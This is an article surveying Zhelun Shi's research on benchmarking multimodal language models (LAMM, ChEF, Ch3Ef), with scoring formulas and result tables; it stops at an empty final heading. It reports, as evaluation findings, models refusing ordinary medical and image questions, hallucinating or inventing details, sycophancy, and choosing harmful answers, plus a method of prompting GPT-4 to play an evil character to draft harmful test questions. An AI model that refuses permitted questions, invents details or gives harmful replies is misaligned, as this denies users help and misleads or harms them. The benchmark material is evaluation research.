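# Zhelun Shi: research on evaluating multimodal large language models

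## Beihang, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the LAMM benchmark, 2022 to 2023

Zhelun Shi is a computer-vision researcher whose papers deal mainly with how to test multimodal large language models (MLLMs). An MLLM is a language model that accepts images or other non-text inputs alongside written instructions and replies in text. Older vision systems usually performed one task each and returned output in a fixed form, such as a category label or the coordinates of a box, which a program could score directly. Because an MLLM replies in sentences, evaluators must decide how to phrase the question and how to interpret the reply, and both decisions can change the score considerably. Shi's work from 2023 onwards has repeatedly addressed this problem, first for ordinary visual tasks and later for whether a model's answers are helpful, honest and harmless.

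Little about Shi's career is on record outside the author lines of papers. The earliest of these, *DanceFormer* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), places Shi at the College of Software of Beihang University in Beijing, with an all-digit university e-mail address that looks like a student number. *LAMM* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds a second affiliation, Shanghai AI Laboratory, and says Shi did the work during an internship there. *Assessment of Multimodal Large Language Models in Alignment with Human Values* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists both institutions, but gives a laboratory e-mail address and calls the Beihang unit the "School of Software". The Hugging Face profile *Zhelun Shi* shows membership of a laboratory group and three papers, but no biography. The entry *Zhelun Shi* in a computer-science author database lists eleven records from 2022 to 2025, with one work appearing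 twice, as a preprint and as a conference paper. Shi's degrees and dates of study are undocumented.

Lu Sheng and Jing Shao are recurring senior co-authors of Shi's papers. Sheng has been an associate professor at the Beihang college since 2019, according to Sheng's *Short Bio*. Shao is a research scientist at the laboratory, and her home page lists her special interest as the properties of models "beyond their accuracy", including robustness and safety. Shi's later papers take the same direction. Sheng and Shao both hold doctorates from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, where they worked with the vision researcher Xiaogang Wang. Sheng's *Publications* page lists papers they wrote together as early as 2017, so Shi joined an existing collaboration. None of these sources names Shi's supervisor.

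The same list includes *DanceFormer*, LAMM and the later evaluation papers under Shi's name. Together with the shared college and co-author, this makes it very likely that one person co-wrote them all. *DanceFormer*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2022, is about generating three-dimensional dance from music, not about language models. Li and colleagues do this in two stages, much as an animator would. One network produces a body pose for each beat, and a second predicts the curves along which the joints move between poses. For training data, animators spent about 15 months recreating 260 dances from online videos, a total of 9.6 hours of dance.

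### How a multimodal model of 2023 worked

LAMM, short for Language-Assisted Multi-Modal, came out in June 2023 and appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that year. Shi is one of its four equal first authors. The project supplied training data, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with scoring rules) and a baseline model. The baseline is a fairly typical example of how research groups built open MLLMs at the time.

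The LAMM model connects the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to Vicuna-13B, a conversational language model with 13 billion parameters. Others had already trained both networks. The software resizes an image to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into 256 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the patch in the context of the whole image. A small trainable layer, the projection, then maps these vectors into the space in which Vicuna represents tokens, or pieces of words. The projected vectors are placed before the instruction's tokens, and Vicuna continues the sequence one token at a time, as it would continue a text.

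Yin and colleagues kept both large networks frozen and trained only the projection and a set of small LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters inside Vicuna's attention layers. For a frozen weight matrix W with d rows and d columns, LoRA adds a correction BA, where B has d rows and 32 columns and A has 32 rows and d columns. Together, B and A contain 64d numbers, compared with d² in W, or roughly one per cent as many when d is several thousand. The model learned to predict each next token of the desired response. Training took less than 24 hours of computing time on Nvidia A100 chips, which made it feasible for a university group. Point clouds, which are sets of points in space that record the shape of a room or an object, were handled in the same way, with their own projection and adapters.

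### The training data

Instruction tuning trains a model on pairs of instructions and desired responses. LAMM's dataset contains 186,098 such pairs for images and 10,262 for point clouds. The image pairs consist of about 49,000 everyday dialogues, 49,000 detailed descriptions, 42,000 dialogues about factual knowledge and 46,000 "visual task" dialogues. For the visual task dialogues, the team used OpenAI's GPT to write sentence templates, then inserted the correct labels, counts or coordinates from existing vision datasets.

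GPT wrote the other three groups entirely, without access to any image. It received captions, object positions, attributes and relationships, or an encyclopedia text for the factual dialogues, and was prompted to answer as if it were looking at the scene. In one published point-cloud dialogue, the answers refer to what "the captions" mention, although the trained model will not be given captions. The same dialogue gives the number of boxes in the room as 16, apparently because GPT added one tall box, six lower boxes and nine boxes of the same material as the door, without allowing for overlap between these groups. Yin and colleagues checked a random tenth of the data by hand and filtered out the faults they found, and they concede that a generator without access to images will miss detail. Training on the data still gave a result 7 per cent better overall on the picture questions of ScienceQA,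 a set of school science problems, than training on the data behind LLaVA, an earlier open MLLM.

### From free text to a score

Researchers had presented LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl mostly through demonstrations and user studies. Yin and colleagues wanted quantitative results. Their benchmark has nine image tasks, with more than 62,000 samples from eleven datasets (counting the smile and hair labels of the face dataset CelebA separately), and three point-cloud tasks.

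Each task begins with a message that defines it and, for most tasks, specifies the form of the answer. The model responds in free text, and a program searches the response for the answer. For classification, the program extracts the nouns and compares them with the correct label, allowing for synonyms. It looks for a number in counting tasks, a set of coordinates in detection tasks, and words inside quotation marks in text recognition tasks. For multiple-choice questions, the model first writes out its reasoning and is then prompted to choose an option.

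Under the binary locating metric, one of two new measures, a model only has to give an object's position, and the reply counts as correct if that point falls inside the box that human annotators drew. This is far more lenient than standard detection scoring, which requires a predicted box to overlap the true one by at least half of their combined area. A model that always named the centre of the picture would score on every image whose object covers the centre. But when a model replied with a box, the program treated two opposite corners as two positions, so a box slightly too large on all sides would miss with both.

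For the GPT metric, GPT compares replies with the reference answer. According to the paper's main text, GPT scores them for accuracy, relevance, fluency, coherence and richness of information, but according to the appendix, it ranks the models' replies and the score comes from the rank. If the score comes from the rank, it depends on which other models are in the test. GPT may also give higher scores to prose like its own, and LAMM was trained on prose written by GPT.

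### The results of 2023

The scores below are for models from mid-2023 and don't measure current ones. The models were tested without any training on the datasets used. Higher scores are better, except for counting, where the figure is the average error.

| Task and dataset | Measure | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl | LAMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (CIFAR-10) | accuracy, % | 60.83 | 46.22 | 42.5 | 37.9 |
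| Object detection (VOC2012) | mAP | 1.42 | 0.92 | 0.158 | 7.20 |
| Science questions (ScienceQA) | accuracy, % | 40.5 | 43.43 | 36.39 | 49.88 |
| Diagram questions (AI2D) | accuracy, % | 18.13 | Failed | 19.31 | 20.92 |
| Captions (Flickr30k) | BLEU-4 | 6.65 | 5.1 | 2.74 | 2.56 |
| Land use from the air (UCMerced) | accuracy, % | 47 | 33.6 | 32.5 | 18.23 |
| Counting (FSC147) | average error | 56.2 | Failed | 60.67 | 46.88 |
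| Reading text (SVT) | word accuracy, % | 37.78 | 16.97 | 30.39 | 29.14 |
| Smiling or not (CelebA) | accuracy, % | Failed | 66.36 | Failed | 57.50 |
| Hair colour (CelebA) | accuracy, % | 46.42 | 43.47 | 40.93 | 56.96 |
| Body keypoints (LSP) | correct points | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

LAMM leads in five of the ten rows that contain numbers. This is a weaker result than the paper's introduction suggests, where the baseline is described as surpassing existing models on image tasks.

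The clearest weakness of all four models was in locating objects. Mean average precision (mAP) runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds the right objects with few false alarms. LAMM scored 7.20, which is very low, and LLaVA scored 1.42, which is close to zero. (The running text of the paper gives LAMM's figure as 4.8, without explanation.) LAMM's lead is also less impressive than it looks, because its training data included detection dialogues that trained it to write coordinates. LAMM led on the lenient metric too, with 31.2 per cent, followed by LLaVA with 14.73, MiniGPT-4 with 13.12 and mPLUG-Owl with 4.42. One of the paper's illustrations shows how imprecise LAMM's answers about position could be. When asked for a box around a flying bird, it gave a thin horizontal strip, and when asked for the bird's position, it gave a point just below that strip.

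The models did little better at counting. Many of the test images contain dozens or hundreds of objects, and the models often replied that they could not count them accurately. On images with fewer than ten objects, their counts were close but seldom exact.

LAMM scored lowest on captioning by BLEU-4, which measures how much a caption's short word sequences overlap with those in human captions. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the metric, since a long, detailed description shares fewer phrases with a one-line reference. In the example they print, GPT ranked LAMM's caption above LLaVA's. Their complaint about BLEU is reasonable, but LLaVA still scored higher on the GPT metric across a mixture of tasks, with 50.16 to LAMM's 48.44.

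### Poor vision or poor formatting

The "Failed" entries cover different kinds of failure. MiniGPT-4 failed at counting because it gave no specific number for most images. LLaVA failed on smiles because it answered "yes" every time, which would have scored roughly 50 per cent on a dataset where about half the faces smile. All four models gave positions for body keypoints, but none within an acceptable distance. Only the keypoint failure is plainly an error about where things are in the picture. The counting failure could come from a model that recognises the objects well enough but does not give a specific number.

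Ordinary low scores are ambiguous in the same way. AI2D questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25 per cent, but the three models with a score were all below 21. Weak vision alone should leave a model near chance, so these scores suggest that many replies contained no option the program could recognise, or that the models favoured certain letters regardless of the question. In text recognition, models are told to list words, but the program counts only words in quotation marks, so a model that transcribed a shop sign perfectly without the marks would score zero.

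Yin and colleagues noticed one such case themselves. Shown a CIFAR-10 image of a car, 32 pixels on a side, LAMM answered "Fiat 500L 2012", and the program marked it wrong because the label was "car". They take the answer as evidence of fine-grained recognition and support it with a photograph of a real Fiat 500L, which does look similar. The scoring was unfair, since a Fiat is a car, but an image that small is hardly enough to identify the make and year, and LAMM may well have invented them. A more lenient judge would have accepted the answer along with these doubtful details.

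The prompts were also a problem. As printed in the appendix, the prompt for fine-grained classification gives image captioning as the model's primary task, and the one for faces gives text recognition. This may be a mistake made in preparing the figure, but if the models received those prompts, the low scores on UCMerced and CelebA partly reflect the contradictory instructions. Prompt wording clearly affected LLaVA's accuracy on the ScienceQA pictures, which rose when the prompt defined the task and asked for reasoning first.

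Further training helps partly to tell the two explanations apart. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 raised LAMM's accuracy on that dataset from 37.9 to 91.2 per cent. The image encoder stayed frozen, so its output must already have contained the information needed to classify the pictures. Fine-tuning changed how the language model used that information and phrased its reply. It raised the detection score only to 13.48, which suggests that the model had a deficit in locating objects that practice with the answer format could not fix.

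The point-cloud results show that a fine-tuned score can also be misleadingly high. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about scanned rooms rose from 26.54 to 99.89 per cent, and Yin and colleagues suspect overfitting. Another likely cause is that GPT wrote the wrong options. For a question about the shape of a toilet, the choices were "oval shape toilet" and five others that included a star and a heart. A model could learn to pick the odd phrasing or the sensible object without using the point cloud.

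Yin and colleagues warn that their metrics may fluctuate between experiments because the models' outputs vary so much, and they call for more stable metrics. Shi worked on this as first author of the next benchmark, ChEF. For some tasks, ChEF compares the probabilities a model assigns to fixed candidate answers instead of searching through free text.

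## ChEF: a standard way to test multimodal models, November 2023

By the autumn of 2023 several groups had published benchmarks for MLLMs, each with its own question format and scoring method. MME turned every task into yes-or-no questions, MMBench and SEEDBench used multiple choice, and LAMM's program searched free text for the answer, so scores from different benchmarks were hard to compare. The rules for reading replies could also favour some models within a single benchmark. MMBench's scoring begins with a program that looks for the chosen option in the reply. When Shi, Wang and colleagues repeated this step in *ChEF* (2023), the program extracted a choice from 91.52 per cent of the replies by InstructBLIP, another MLLM of 2023, but from only 14.78 per cent of LLaVA's.

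ChEF (Comprehensive Evaluation Framework) is software that divides every test into four parts, so an evaluator can change one and keep the other three fixed.

### Four parts make a recipe

The Scenario is a dataset and its task. The Instruction is how the question is put to the model, which can be in a standard wording, in an alternative from a pool of wordings, or with solved examples before it. The Inferencer is how the answer is obtained. Under Direct, the model writes freely, as in LAMM. Under chain of thought (CoT), the prompt tells the model to reason step by step. Under perplexity (PPL), the software finds which of a fixed set of candidate answers the model assigns the highest probability. Evaluators can also combine these methods over several turns. The Metric is the scoring function, such as accuracy.

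A recipe combines one choice of each part. According to OpenLAMM's documentation page *Custom Benchmark*, the user writes the recipe into a configuration file. The program then builds a query for each sample, runs the model, saves the outputs and computes the score from the saved file. Another page, *Default Benchmark*, recommends running LAMM's own tasks through ChEF too. It also says that the metric in which GPT ranked the models' replies is no longer applicable.

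The recipe for object detection on VOC2012, a set of photographs with boxes drawn around the objects, differs a good deal from LAMM's test, in which the model had to write out coordinates. ChEF turns the task into two rounds of multiple choice:

1. The evaluator shows the image and asks what is in it. The candidates are names of object categories, and the software takes the one with the best perplexity as the model's answer.
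2. The evaluator asks for the box around that object. The candidates are the true box and several wrong ones, which the software makes by randomly shifting and rescaling the true box. Again it takes the candidate with the best perplexity.

The score is plain accuracy, and random guessing would get 25 per cent.

### Choosing by perplexity

Shi and colleagues describe perplexity scoring only in words. In the standard definition, the software places a candidate answer after the image and question and reads off the probability that the model gives to each of the candidate's tokens, in order. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

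PPL = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

The candidate with the lowest perplexity wins. Suppose two candidates have two tokens each. The first has token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.2 and give a perplexity of 2.24. The second has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which multiply to 0.09 and give a perplexity of 3.33, so the first wins. An ordinary average of the probabilities would have favored the second (0.5 against 0.45). Perplexity uses the geometric mean, so one very improbable token raises it sharply. The exponent keeps long candidates from losing merely because they have more tokens.

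### Nine models on nine scenarios

The evaluation covered nine open models from 2023. The table gives percentage accuracy on seven of the nine scenarios. It omits MME and Omnibenchmark, a test of fine-grained classification.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | Flickr30k | VOC2012 | FSC147 | ScienceQA | MMBench | SEEDBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 89.40 | 80.80 | 26.01 | 24.11 | 46.55 | 43.13 | 46.45 |
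| LAMM | 80.70 | 72.50 | 29.58 | 19.33 | 52.75 | 44.47 | 47.03 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 80.80 | 71.50 | 26.51 | 22.52 | 47.00 | 54.34 | 46.48 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 79.67 | 79.20 | 28.50 | 20.92 | 48.44 | 49.57 | 42.81 |
| Otter | 81.34 | 71.30 | 27.15 | 20.00 | 50.22 | 53.91 | 36.40 |
| LLaMA-Adapter-v2 | 70.17 | 79.50 | 31.60 | 21.26 | 54.34 | 57.06 | 35.41 |
| InstructBLIP | 84.27 | 79.40 | 27.65 | 25.04 | 55.18 | 65.73 | 50.81 |
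| Shikra | 68.71 | 94.70 | 55.23 | 22.43 | 45.21 | 63.26 | 49.79 |
| Kosmos-2 | 88.87 | 85.70 | 54.55 | 21.93 | 34.60 | 32.82 | 46.38 |
| Random choice | 10.00 | 25.00 | 25.00 | 20.00 | 35.80 | 27.57 | 24.27 |

No model was good at everything. InstructBLIP led on five of the nine scenarios but was close to chance at detection. Only Shikra and Kosmos-2, which were specially trained on object positions, did much better than chance at it. The models no longer had to write coordinates, so badly formatted replies can't explain the other seven models' low scores. These scores support the view that most MLLMs of 2023 really were poor at locating objects.

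Kosmos-2 recognised and located objects well but scored below chance on ScienceQA. Shi and colleagues say this was because it could not match the letters A to D to the answers they stood for. On SEEDBench, which ChEF presents without lettered options, Kosmos-2 did about as well as LLaVA, which supports this explanation.

On FSC147, the counting dataset, all nine models scored within about five points of chance, which is 20 per cent. The test is hard because the candidate answers are the true number and the four whole numbers nearest to it. If a picture contains 60 objects, the model must choose 60 over 58, 59, 61 and 62, so even a model that can estimate fairly well could score no better than chance. But the average errors of around 50 objects in LAMM's tests suggest that several of these models could not estimate even roughly.

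### Six further abilities

Beyond visual accuracy, Shi and colleagues tested six abilities, which they call desiderata. They chose abilities that a model would need to deal reliably with people and real surroundings. For all but hallucination, the questions came from MMBench and ScienceQA, and the model reasoned before the software compared the answer options by perplexity.

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The confidence comes from the model's probabilities, so the model doesn't have to state it. The software sorts the n answers by confidence and divides them into ten equal bins. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

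ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence, and acc(Bₘ) is the share that are correct. A bin with an average confidence of 0.8 and 60 per cent correct answers would add 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02, to the total.

Most models did well on this measure. The overall score, 100 minus the error in per cent, ranged from 76.36 for LAMM to 91.25 for InstructBLIP. But a model that guesses with correspondingly low confidence is also well calibrated. Kosmos-2, for example, scored 89.19 with accuracy near chance. Shi and colleagues attribute the good results mainly to low accuracy combined with low confidence. LLaVA and Otter were both overconfident in the tenth of ScienceQA answers where their confidence was highest.

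In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from solved examples in the prompt. The measure, called RIAM in the paper, compares the change in accuracy with how far the model was above chance to begin with:

RIAM = (accuracy with examples − accuracy without) / (accuracy without − chance)

If chance accuracy is 25% and examples raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 55%, the result is 0.2. Examples lowered the accuracy of every model except Otter, whose training included such examples, and Kosmos-2. Choosing examples similar to the question made the results slightly worse, perhaps because the models copied the example's answer. When a model scores below chance, as Kosmos-2 does on ScienceQA, the formula counts an improvement as a decline because the denominator is negative.

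Robustness is the ability to cope with damaged input. The software added noise, blur, weather effects and slight cropping to the images, and typing errors, synonyms and reordered options to the questions. The measure, RRM, is the share of above-chance accuracy that survives:

RRM = (accuracy after corruption − chance) / (accuracy before − chance)

InstructBLIP scored 65.73 on MMBench, where chance is 27.57, and 56.04 after corruption. It kept 28.47 of its 38.16 points above chance, which gives a robustness of 0.75. The paper's table prints 52.50 per cent, the same figure as for LLaMA-Adapter-v2 in the row above. This is probably a copying error, since the printed average for InstructBLIP fits the higher value. Across both datasets, the models other than Kosmos-2 lost between 27 and 53 per cent of their above-chance accuracy. Corrupting the text did much more harm than corrupting the images.

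ChEF tests instruction following by changing the labels of the answer options. Instead of "A", for example, the model must answer with "1" or "first", an arbitrary word such as "Smith", or, in the hardest version, the letter of a different option. The score is the share of replies that match the model's original choice under the new labels, whether or not that choice was right. InstructBLIP had the highest average, 44.47 per cent. When the letters were swapped, most models did worse than chance, which suggests that they kept using the letters in the usual way.

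For language performance, GPT-4 grades the model's written reasoning from 0 to 10, and the score is the average of five gradings. GPT-4 can't see the image and is prompted to assume that everything the model describes is there, so it doesn't penalize invented details. Only questions the model answered correctly count. On one such question, about which animal's feet are adapted for digging, Shikra reasoned that the answer was "badger", which was not an option, and then chose the correct answer, groundhog. GPT-4 gave this reasoning 6 out of 10, which seems generous.

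ChEF tests for hallucination by asking whether particular objects are in a photograph. Some are present, and in the hardest set of questions the absent ones include objects that often appear in similar scenes. InstructBLIP answered 80.63 per cent of this set correctly. LLaVA and Kosmos-2 chose "yes" every time and scored 50 per cent. LLaVA had also answered "yes" to every question about smiles in LAMM's free-text test, so the new method of answering did not remove this bias. A model that always chooses "yes" may not be using the image at all, which is a different fault from mistakenly detecting absent objects.

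### Stable scores and favourite letters

Shi and colleagues chose the standard recipe for each scenario largely by how little the scores changed when they reworded the question. They tested three models on CIFAR-10 and ScienceQA. On CIFAR-10, accuracy varied widely with the wording when the models answered in free form. Perplexity scoring reduced this variation considerably and raised accuracy. On ScienceQA, step-by-step reasoning alone raised accuracy slightly but didn't make it more stable. The best combination there was reasoning followed by perplexity scoring.

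This is good evidence that perplexity scoring reduces one source of noise, but weaker evidence that the scores are right, since a model that always rates "yes" as more likely would also give very stable results.

Multiple choice has a similar weakness. On MMBench, LLaVA and LAMM preferred option D to option C, and Shikra preferred A to D. Answers with a favoured letter were less often correct. Perplexity scoring guarantees that the answer is one of the letters, but a model that finds D probable whatever the question will still choose it too often. MMBench has a stricter mode, CircularEval, which repeats each question with the options in a different order and requires the right answer every time. InstructBLIP's score fell from 65.73 to 46.8 per cent in this mode, and LLaVA's fell from 43.13 to 10.24. Shi and colleagues kept the lenient mode as standard because they wanted to measure vision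 and consistency separately. The MMBench scores in the table above therefore include many answers that a model would have changed if the options had been in another order.

### The same pictures under two methods

CIFAR-10 shows how much the method matters. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Model | LAMM's free-text method | ChEF, choice among ten names |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 60.83 | 89.40 |
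| MiniGPT-4 | 46.22 | 80.80 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 42.5 | 79.67 |
| LAMM | 37.9 | 80.70 |

The comparison is most reliable for LAMM, because the model's file name in OpenLAMM's documentation indicates 13 billion parameters, LoRA adapters of size 32 and 186,000 training pairs, as in the original. Part of LLaVA's gain may come from a difference in version, since several existed in 2023 and ChEF used one built on MPT, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

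LAMM's gain of 42.8 points is about four fifths of the gain from fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, and it required no training. Much of the original low score must therefore have come from the way the program read the replies. But choosing among candidates is also easier than naming an object unaided. LAMM could no longer lose a point by answering "Fiat 500L 2012", and it could be right even when it gave the correct name a low probability, as long as it gave the other nine lower ones. The score of 80.70 measures whether the model can tell ten known categories apart, whereas someone who asks an assistant what is in a photograph doesn't supply a list of possible answers.

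### Limits and current practice

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that ChEF covered few datasets and models, that rewording still changed the scores somewhat, and that it was still unclear how useful GPT was as a judge. ChEF also didn't test for safety or bias, such as whether a model would refuse a harmful request or treat people fairly. In 2024, the team reused ChEF's parts to test models against human values.

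Perplexity scoring also requires a model's probabilities, which companies often withhold, so the team could not measure the calibration of OpenAI's GPT-4V or Google's Bard. In a small comparison with 30 questions from each dataset, GPT-4V, the best commercial model, scored 96.67 per cent on ScienceQA and 93.80 on MMBench, already near the maximum.

Recent benchmarks often let the model write freely, as LAMM did, but extract the answer from its reply more carefully. In *LEMON* (2026), a test on instructional videos, a program first looks for an option letter in the usual places, and OpenAI's GPT-4o works out the choice if that fails. This second step can matter a great deal, since fixed patterns failed to find an answer in about half of the cases in *MEENA (PersianMMMU)* (2025), a collection of exam questions.

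Free-form answers also suit models that reason before they answer. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of text-based language models, reports that choosing among candidate answers by likelihood considerably limits the models' ability to solve problems. This objection applies mainly to ChEF's single-round recipes, since its ScienceQA and MMBench recipes let the model reason first.

A small model can serve as the judge. *Faithful GRPO* (2026) used one with 4 billion parameters to extract answers and compare them with the correct ones. It agreed almost perfectly with GPT-5 (a kappa of 0.997, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), although two language models could share the same errors. *ASTERISM* (2026), which tests whether MLLMs use all the images they receive, uses a program instead of a language-model judge. Each question has a definite answer format, and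 the program takes the last explicit answer and rejects replies that name several options. A human annotator who could not see the program's decisions agreed with it on 599 of 600 replies from a model that reasons at length.

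## Ch3Ef: testing alignment with human values, 2024

In January 2024, a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory compared OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro with six open models in *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond* (Lu, Qian and colleagues, 2024). The team wrote some 230 test cases by hand, covering text, code, images and video. Shi is one of 36 authors, listed alphabetically. According to the statement of contributions, Shi, Hongxing Fan and Zhipin Wang produced all the cases on general image ability. Other authors wrote the cases testing whether replies to images were safe and truthful.

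The models understood the main content of a picture but had trouble locating objects precisely and reading charts. When shown a blank image, Gemini, LLaVA and LAMM tended to make up an answer, while GPT-4 said it was empty. Lu and colleagues also found it fairly easy to get dangerous replies from Gemini Pro using images. Hand-made cases can show that such faults exist, but not how common they are. Two months later, ten of the researchers, including Shi and those who wrote the image safety cases, released a dataset for measuring such faults.

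### Three levels of alignment

The dataset's name is Ch3Ef, after the three h's of "helpful, honest and harmless" (hhh). Shi and colleagues took these principles from work on text-only language models. They sort tests of MLLMs into three levels:

- **A1, alignment in semantics:** the model has to perceive what is in an image. Classification, counting and most of LAMM's other image tasks belong here.
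- **A2, alignment in logic:** the model has to combine the image with knowledge and reasoning, as in ScienceQA and MMBench.
- **A3, alignment with human values:** the model has to respond as people would want in a practical situation.

They argue that success at A1 and A2 doesn't guarantee success at A3. For example, a driving assistant that navigates well must also avoid misleading the driver in poor visibility and discourage unlawful decisions. Their results fit this argument. InternLM-XComposer2 had the best scores of the open models on ScienceQA (86.56 per cent) and MMBench (82.74), yet it chose the harmless answer only 22.54 per cent of the time. MiniGPT-4 scored 45.71 and 55.02 on those reasoning tests but did slightly better on harmlessness, at 23.66.

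This argument is the closest Shi has come to publishing a view on alignment, and all ten authors share it. The database entry *Zhelun Shi* lists the paper only as a preprint. A workshop at the ICML machine-learning conference used the dataset in a competition, and the files released for it omit the correct answers. Li and Dong (2024) spoke about the competition in *TiFA Challenge Takeaways*. Lijun Li is a co-author of Ch3Ef, but Shi was not a speaker.

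### How the team wrote the questions

Ch3Ef has 1,002 samples in 12 domains and 46 tasks. Each sample has one or more images, a question and three possible answers, one of which is correct.

The 22 helpful tasks range from interpreting comics and medical scans to planning a robot's actions. The seven honest tasks cover uncertainty, hallucination and sycophancy (going along with a user's false statement about a picture). For example, a model might be asked which song someone in a photograph is playing, and an honest model should admit that it can't tell. The 17 harmless tasks cover discrimination, toxic language, illegal activities, physical and psychological harm, and privacy. In one privacy task, a model should avoid inferring personal information about someone from a picture.

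The images came from the web and 27 existing datasets, and the team also generated some for illegal activities with OpenAI's DALL-E 3. For the helpful tasks, annotators reworded questions from the existing datasets. For the other tasks, GPT-4 (GPT-4V in the paper's main text) wrote drafts and annotators edited them. The team got questions for one of the honest tasks by asking GPT-4 for something simple that an AI could not do. They got harmful questions by instructing it to play a cruel, deceitful and disloyal character and to ask something about the image with evil intent. Annotators then made the questions sound more natural.

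The answer options began as free replies from several open MLLMs. Annotators ranked the replies, judged which were correct and trimmed them to similar lengths. If no reply gave the opposite answer, the annotators wrote one. The wrong options are therefore often actual model mistakes, which are more realistic than invented ones.

### The scores

For the open models, the software chose the option with the lowest perplexity, as in ChEF. For GPT-4V and Gemini-Pro, the team collected answers through the companies' services and graded them by hand. In a separate check covering all the harmless questions, the team also hand-graded free-form answers from the open models. The table gives percentages.

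| Model | Helpful | Honest | Harmless, by perplexity | Harmless, graded by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 66.40 | 92.81 | – | 92.40 |
| Gemini-Pro | about 50 | 69.93 | – | 38.03 |
| Qwen-VL | 41.09 | 61.44 | 23.66 | 47.89 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45.14 | 44.44 | 23.66 | 39.44 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 44.94 | 54.25 | 22.54 | 25.63 |
| LAMM 1.0 | 35.02 | 38.56 | 18.31 | 27.04 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 43.32 | 48.37 | 14.37 | 16.61 |
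| LAMM 1.5 | 42.91 | 50.98 | 12.11 | 27.32 |
| Shikra | 37.65 | 44.44 | 9.58 | 10.42 |
| InstructBLIP | 34.21 | 45.75 | 9.30 | 8.45 |
| LLaMA-Adapter-v2 | 40.28 | 34.64 | 6.48 | 5.92 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 27.73 | 45.10 | 5.07 | 2.54 |
| Otter | 40.08 | 35.29 | 4.23 | 6.77 |
| Kosmos-2 | 37.25 | 31.37 | 3.38 | 11.27 |
| Random choice | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | – |

In the perplexity-based evaluation, nine of the twelve open models scored below 50 on honest and nine scored below 20 on harmless. GPT-4V was far ahead on both but did less well on helpful, which Shi and colleagues attribute partly to it declining to answer. GPT-4 had also refused medical image questions in the January report, and Ch3Ef counts medical images under helpful. Refusing does little to lower the harmless score, because the team designed those questions to invite harmful replies. A high harmless score is therefore informative only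 alongside the helpful score.

### Why the open models scored below chance

A model guessing among three options would get about 33 per cent of the 355 harmless questions right, and would almost always score between 28 and 38 per cent. Every open model scored below 24 per cent, so they must have chosen the harmful options more often than chance. The calibration results support this. Otter chose correctly 4.23 per cent of the time, and its calibration error of 75.81 implies an average confidence of about 80 per cent, so it seldom gave a harmful answer and a safe one similar probabilities.

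The way the team made the options probably lowered the scores further. Perplexity scoring favours wording to which a model assigns a high probability, and many of the harmful options came from replies by open MLLMs. If no model had refused a request, an annotator had to write the refusal, which may have read less like a typical model's reply. A model could therefore select the harmful option partly because of its style.

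Grading free answers by hand avoids this problem. It raised the harmless score of nine of the twelve models and doubled Qwen-VL's. But even Qwen-VL gave an acceptable answer less than half the time, so the large gap between the open models and GPT-4V was real. Gemini-Pro's lead over the open models on the harmless score disappeared when people graded every model, with Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-4 both scoring higher.

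Hand grading also undermines one of the paper's conclusions about training. LAMM 1.5, a later version with more supervised fine-tuning, scored higher than LAMM 1.0 on helpful and honest but lower on harmless (12.11, down from 18.31). Shi and colleagues infer that MLLM developers need to improve vision without losing the language model's existing alignment. But hand grading found almost no difference between the two versions, which gave 96 and 97 acceptable answers out of 355.

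The paper also recommends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from people's preferences between answers, because LLaVA-RLHF outperformed LLaVA 1.5. However, LLaVA-RLHF's three scores in the figure appear to be identical to those of InternLM-XComposer2 in the main table. A coincidence is very unlikely with samples of this size, so one set was probably copied by mistake, and the comparison is unreliable.

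Shi and colleagues report considerable agreement between perplexity scoring and human graders, at 77.45 per cent on helpful, 70.90 on honest and 79.77 on harmless. However, the graders rejected about 81 per cent of the harmless answers, so a program that marked every answer wrong would have agreed with them at least as often. On helpful, such a program would have reached about 75 per cent. Perplexity scoring clearly did better than such a program only on honest, where the graders accepted about 57 per cent of the answers. The two methods also ranked MiniGPT-4 differently on helpful. It scored highest of the open models by perplexity and lowest by hand, although the hand grading covered only part of the helpful questions.

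### Confidence and saying "I do not know"

Ch3Ef's honest tasks test whether a model expresses doubt in words, because calibration depends on probabilities that a user normally doesn't see. A perfectly calibrated model that is right only 60 per cent of the time may still state every answer as fact.

Shikra was well calibrated on MMBench, with an error of only 4.03 per cent, but it chose the honest answer in Ch3Ef less than half the time. Calibration was also worse on Ch3Ef's honesty questions, where the twelve open models had errors between 13 and 29 per cent.

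Declining to answer when unsure can lower a model's score on other tests. Qwen-VL had the highest honesty score of the open models, but when asked to name the objects in CIFAR-10's tiny, blurred pictures, it often replied that it could not recognise them. Its accuracy in free text was only 18.74 per cent, rising to 75.14 per cent when the software made it choose among ten names. Qwen-VL evidently had useful information about many pictures that it did not name. Whether this caution is desirable depends on how much a wrong answer would matter to the user.

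Perplexity scoring tests only whether a model prefers an honest answer that someone has already written, not whether it would volunteer its doubts. In the hand-graded part of the honest questions, Qwen-VL scored 69.23 per cent by perplexity, but 83.33 per cent of its free answers were acceptable. Otter's score fell from 46.15 per cent by perplexity to 34.62 per cent for free answers.

### Small samples

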